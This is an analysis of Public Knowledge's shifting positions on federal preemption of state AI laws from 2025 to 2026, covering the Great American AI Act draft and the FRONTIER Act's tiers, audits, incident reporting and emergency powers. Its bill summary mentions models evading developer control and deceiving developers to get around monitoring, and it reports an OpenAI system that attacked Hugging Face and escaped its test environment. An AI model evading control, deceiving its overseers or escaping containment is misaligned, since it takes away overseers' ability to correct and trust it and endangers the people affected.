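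The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. A month later Public Knowledge, the CFA and 11 other groups cited that vote to try to revive their competition agenda. In a letter to Schumer (Demand Progress, 2025), they pointed out that two competition bills had cleared committee by 20–2 and 16–6 in 2022 and died because he never brought them to the floor. They argued that big technology companies tend to lose when senators have to vote in public. The argument has some merit, but the AI vote is a generous comparison because it only kept existing state powers in place, while the competition bills would have forced Apple, Google and Amazon to change how they do business.

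Later in 2025, more than 250 organisations opposed a second attempt to preempt state AI laws, in a defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*. Congress left the provision out. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Ben Winters of the CFA called the order a "last-ditch effort to prop up Big Tech" in *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on AI Preemption*. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC later disputed the FTC's power to override them too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

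The third attempt to preempt state AI laws divided the opposition, because it had a Democratic sponsor and offered something in return. In May 2026 Representative Lori Trahan was negotiating a federal AI bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) organised a letter urging her to walk away and to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws. Public Citizen signed it, along with Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, but Public Knowledge, EFF, EPIC and the CFA did not.

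The two representatives released their draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. More than 130 signatories asked Congress to reject it in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), dated 18 June. They included Public Citizen, the CFA and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. Public Knowledge, EFF and EPIC did not sign. According to the Office of Lori Trahan, Public Knowledge separately opposed the preemption clause and told the sponsors that it was ready to work on a better version.

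Supporters of the draft stressed that states could still regulate how companies *deploy* AI. The June letter's main argument was that deployment couldn't be cleanly separated from development. If a state forbids a chatbot to explain how to build a bioweapon, the developer has to train the model to refuse, and training is development. Companies could use the same reasoning to challenge rules on child abuse images or biased lending. They wouldn't need to win, because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years in court.

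This is a good argument about laws on what a model will produce, but a weaker one about laws on how businesses use a model. For instance, a state can require a bank to let customers appeal to a human without anyone having to retrain a model. Litigation would remain a threat in both cases, since the companies could afford to test the boundary in court and many states could not.

The signatures on the main joint documents show how much the coalition changed:

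| Document | Public Knowledge | EFF | EPIC | CFA | Public Citizen | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-model letter, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Shadow Report, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Letter against the ten-year ban, May 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ARI, Encode AI |
| Letter to Schumer, August 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | None |
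| Letter to Trahan, May 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Encode AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Letter against the Great American AI Act, June 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Alliance for Secure AI |

A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. EPIC, for example, signed neither letter in 2026, but it told Congress in testimony on a privacy bill that weak rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal privacy law (EPIC).

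### Who still objected to the successor bill?

Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with much narrower preemption, and Public Knowledge backed it the following month. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, shows that several safety advocates had already welcomed the bill. One was Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had asked Trahan in May to refuse any preemption deal. He called the new bill meaningfully better but said important issues remained. Another was Nat Purser, who had criticised preemption on behalf of Public Knowledge and now worked for AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits.

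The other four consumer and digital rights groups (EFF, EPIC, the CFA and Public Citizen) are not among the supporters listed in that release. But none of them seems to have publicly opposed the FRONTIER Act itself, so it would be wrong to count them as opponents based on what they said about the June draft.

Public Citizen has the clearest reason to object to the FRONTIER Act. It had asked Trahan to reject preemption altogether, and the bill would still bar states from putting new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Public Knowledge was willing to give up some state power in exchange for federal rules on frontier models, and this is probably the two groups' most important disagreement.

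Public Citizen's other complaint is now somewhat weaker. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (Public Citizen, 2026), it objected that the June draft did nothing about discrimination, fraud, AI companions or market concentration. The FRONTIER Act doesn't address these problems either, but it leaves states much freer to do so. The CFA complained in *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) that the draft would create a "weak and convoluted regulatory state". That objection could still apply, since the new bill relies on private auditors and a new office in the Commerce Department.

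The better-documented criticism of the FRONTIER Act came from the safety side. Besides ARI's objection about release decisions, AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. In November Trahan moved closer to the consumer groups by calling for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. The June letter's signatories had asked for such a floor. But as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

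## What influence has it had in Congress, and why did it back a frontier AI bill in 2026?

Public Knowledge has had good access to Congress, and some of its ideas have appeared in bills, but it has had much less influence on enacted law. Its clearest success on AI is probably the Senate's 2025 vote against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, for which it shares credit with well over a hundred other organisations. The FRONTIER Act is a better test of its influence, because the sponsors rewrote their draft after Public Knowledge objected and then won its support.

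### Testimony and the Senate roadmap

On 8 November 2023 Chris Lewis testified on privacy and liability at one of Schumer's closed AI Insight Forums. In his written statement, Lewis (2023) asked first for a comprehensive federal privacy law like the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan House bill that had expired at the end of the previous Congress. The bill would have limited companies to the personal data they need and let people see, correct and delete the data companies hold on them. Lewis thought such a law would also help competition in AI, because the largest companies gather data through their own services while start-ups generally have to rely on intermediaries.

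He was more tentative about liability and admitted that Public Knowledge had no comprehensive proposal. He wanted courts to apply existing law where it fits. He thought people who use AI maliciously or negligently should be held responsible, but that developers and deployers should be liable for faults built into a system. They are sometimes the only ones who can see the model, its training data and its test results. He also asked for the digital regulator and suggested that it could write liability safe harbours. Four months later, Garcia proposed a safe harbour for open models.

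Schumer's group published its roadmap in May 2024. In Public Knowledge's response, Lewis welcomed the roadmap's attention to discrimination, labour problems and deepfakes, and its support for a privacy law. But he thought it did too little for competition, and it left out fair use and any lasting system of oversight.

This is weak evidence of influence. Lewis noted in testimony that think tanks, trade associations, the Biden administration and Schumer had already called for a privacy law. The senators took up a request that almost everyone was making, but not the proposal for a regulator, which was much more distinctive of Public Knowledge.

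### Whose idea was the digital regulator?

Bennet's bill for a Digital Platform Commission is a better example of an idea that Congress may have taken from Public Knowledge. Feld's book, published three years before the bill, also proposed an expert body to oversee platforms. But only Public Knowledge is cited as saying that Bennet drew on the book, and other people were promoting similar agencies at the time. Weiser (2022), then Colorado's attorney general, called Bennet's bill an important proposal in a letter about a separate competition bill. He cited an April 2022 essay by Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, for a discussion of such proposals, and based his own view of how the agency should work on an article he had published in 2017. Feld probably contributed to the bill, but it's hard to say how much.

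Congress did not pass it. On its home page in April 2026, Public Knowledge was still asking supporters to tell Congress to create a digital regulator.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It ran to 269 pages, ArcaMax reported, and came days after President Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft borrowed many safety provisions from state frontier AI laws and also covered unrelated matters, such as disclosing mass layoffs linked to AI. In return, the draft would bar states from regulating AI development for three years.

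Public Knowledge opposed the draft because of that clause. It warned that the clause would prevent states from adopting even light-touch rules on transparency and evaluation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, keeping the frontier-safety part of the draft and limiting preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address. In August, Garcia called the bill "the best proposal (so far)" and wrote that the frontier needs "real rules, not voluntary guardrails". Trahan's office publicised the endorsement and presented the rewrite as an answer to Public Knowledge's central concern. That account suits both the sponsors, who can say they won over a sceptical consumer group, and Public Knowledge, which can say the sponsors listened to it.

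The new bill still does some of what Public Knowledge objected to in June. It would permanently bar states from imposing their own transparency or evaluation duties on developers to address catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge therefore accepted a permanent restriction on states in exchange for a much narrower scope. This fits Purser's argument on its behalf in March that the country needs a federal framework and that preemption alone doesn't provide one.

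### What the bill would do

The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives larger developers more duties. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
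| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

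The count of operations includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. A five-person company that fine-tunes someone else's open frontier model might therefore qualify as a frontier developer, although the wording is unclear. If so, it would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but it would not need an auditor.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

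- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Most of the harms Public Knowledge has traditionally worked on fall outside this definition. A biased hiring tool doesn't qualify, and neither do thousands of separate frauds, even if victims lose well over $1 billion in total.

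The definition includes a version of marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Because other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer can't defend a dangerous model on the grounds that an earlier model was nearly as dangerous.

#### Audits, and whether safety has to be adequate

The annual audit of a large developer checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. A verifier has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's practices are good enough, and must report at least every six months. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This principle is sensible but difficult to apply, because two competent verifiers could easily disagree about how much useful coding help justifies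 a small chance of a very deadly attack.

If a verifier finds that a company's safeguards against helping people make biological weapons are weak, the company has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the company must send the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

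This procedure does not expressly require the company to fix its safeguards if the verifier still thinks they are inadequate. Its fines are for failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing it access or misleading the government. The lack of a requirement to fix the safeguards is the bill's most serious weakness, especially for a group that wanted binding rules.

Regulators might be able to close part of the gap. The Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and its rules on verifiers must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which it could perhaps use to order repairs. Verifiers also have a reason to be strict, because they can lose their licences if models they verified prove inadequately protected. They keep their licences if they identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. But a company willing to accept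 bad publicity could keep running a model that its verifier considers unsafe, as long as the danger isn't imminent.

#### Incidents and the emergency power

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the government. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The requirement would also cover internal models, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the system that attacked Hugging Face.

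The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two steps:

- A provisional order can take effect at once, before the department has finished its analysis, and lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, but a court can't block it except on constitutional grounds.
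- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it with a new finding, and the developer can challenge it in court.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders would be a strong power over closed models but much less effective for open ones, because they bind the developer and people who knowingly act with it, and strangers may already have copies of the weights. The bill doesn't forbid open release, but releasing weights can trigger a new public report that includes the developer's risk assessments.

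#### What states keep

The preemption clause covers only developers' duties concerning catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. Attorneys general in those states could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal law, which would restore some of the enforcement power the states would lose.

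#### Licensing the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, not models. A large developer would have to register before building or running a frontier model, but would only have to list its owners, addresses and contacts and pay a fee. No official would have to approve the model first.

The Trump administration may have gone further without a statute. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework for frontier models a de facto licensing system and points out that it hasn't been published, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. The bill would limit that kind of discretion by making the emergency process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds.

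#### The office that would run it

King praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. But nearly everything then depends on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* contrasts that official's many duties with how little the bill does to establish the office, which appears in a definition. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and the only dedicated funding is a fee to cover the cost of registration.

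It also differs greatly from Feld's independent commission, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the person in charge. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* adds that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. Members of the public could confidentially report safety incidents, but a company can break the rules for a long time before an incident occurs.

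### Did Public Knowledge change the bill?

Trahan credited Public Knowledge's "rigorous, good-faith feedback" as a big reason for the bill's strength. The group objected to preemption and worked with the sponsors, who narrowed the clause, so it seems to deserve at least some credit.

But many others also objected to the draft. The House Democrats' own Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy refused to support it on the day it came out (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026), which was a serious problem for a Democratic sponsor. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states then wrote to oppose the preemption clause, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. Two days later, the signatories of a coalition letter organised by Demand Progress conceded that the draft had some worthwhile provisions but called the rest "wrapping" around a ban on state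 regulation. Even Bullock, who thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet, judged it harmful overall because of preemption.

With that much opposition, the sponsors would probably have had to narrow the clause whatever Public Knowledge did. The bill's central mechanism also has other supporters. Fathom, which wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework so far for such verifiers. Public Knowledge had also asked for audits, but its main proposal was a public regulator.

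The escape of OpenAI's system in July is a weaker explanation for the rewrite. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited a model's escape from its test environment that week in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and the incident must have helped the bill win support. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the text as the product of seven weeks' work, most of it done before the news. The incident is more likely to explain the bill's urgency and warm reception than its narrower preemption.

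Public Knowledge may have mattered more after the rewrite than during it. Several consumer groups had attacked the June draft, and Trahan needed supporters from outside the AI safety world. Public Knowledge was particularly useful because it had opposed the draft and was known for defending open models. Trahan called its support "critical" to broadening the coalition.

### A reversal or an extension?

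Between June and August 2026, the bill changed more than Public Knowledge did, as the sponsors narrowed the preemption the group had objected to. The group's position has changed more since 2024, when Garcia and his colleagues doubted that a few giant models would last as a legal category. Public Knowledge now supports a bill built on that category. In March 2025 Garcia was still asking the White House for voluntary standards, though he wanted audits to be enforceable. By August 2026 he wanted binding rules at every stage of a model's life.

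Backing the bill reversed Public Knowledge's position on frontier models as a category, but its earlier doubt was a good one. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 computation threshold but never lower it. If a developer matches today's most dangerous abilities with a tenth of the computation, its model could fall outside the law until Congress amends it. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to take better algorithms into account, which is strange because the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold in response.

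In other ways the endorsement extends what Public Knowledge already believed. The bill puts its heaviest duties on the richest companies, allows open release and discounts information that is already public, all of which resemble requests in the 2024 filing. Public Knowledge had also sought binding oversight of development before, when Lewis responded to the Senate roadmap by asking for a regulator with authority over "the development of artificial intelligence". However, he wanted a general regulator, while the FRONTIER Act would create a specialised office for catastrophic risk.

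The most likely reason for the change is that the risks became much easier to demonstrate. Public Knowledge had asked for clear evidence before the government restricted a useful technology, and by August 2026 there was much more of it. But Garcia's "(so far)" allows for a better bill, and supporting this one doesn't commit Public Knowledge to the frontier licensing that safety advocates proposed in 2023.

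### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still pending in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. ARI also still objected to the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

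Meanwhile, the White House has worked with companies directly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes a voluntary agreement between the administration and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation. He considers it positive in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The agreement would not meet the standard Garcia set in August, because Garcia wanted legal duties instead of voluntary ones. The FRONTIER Act would create legal duties, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
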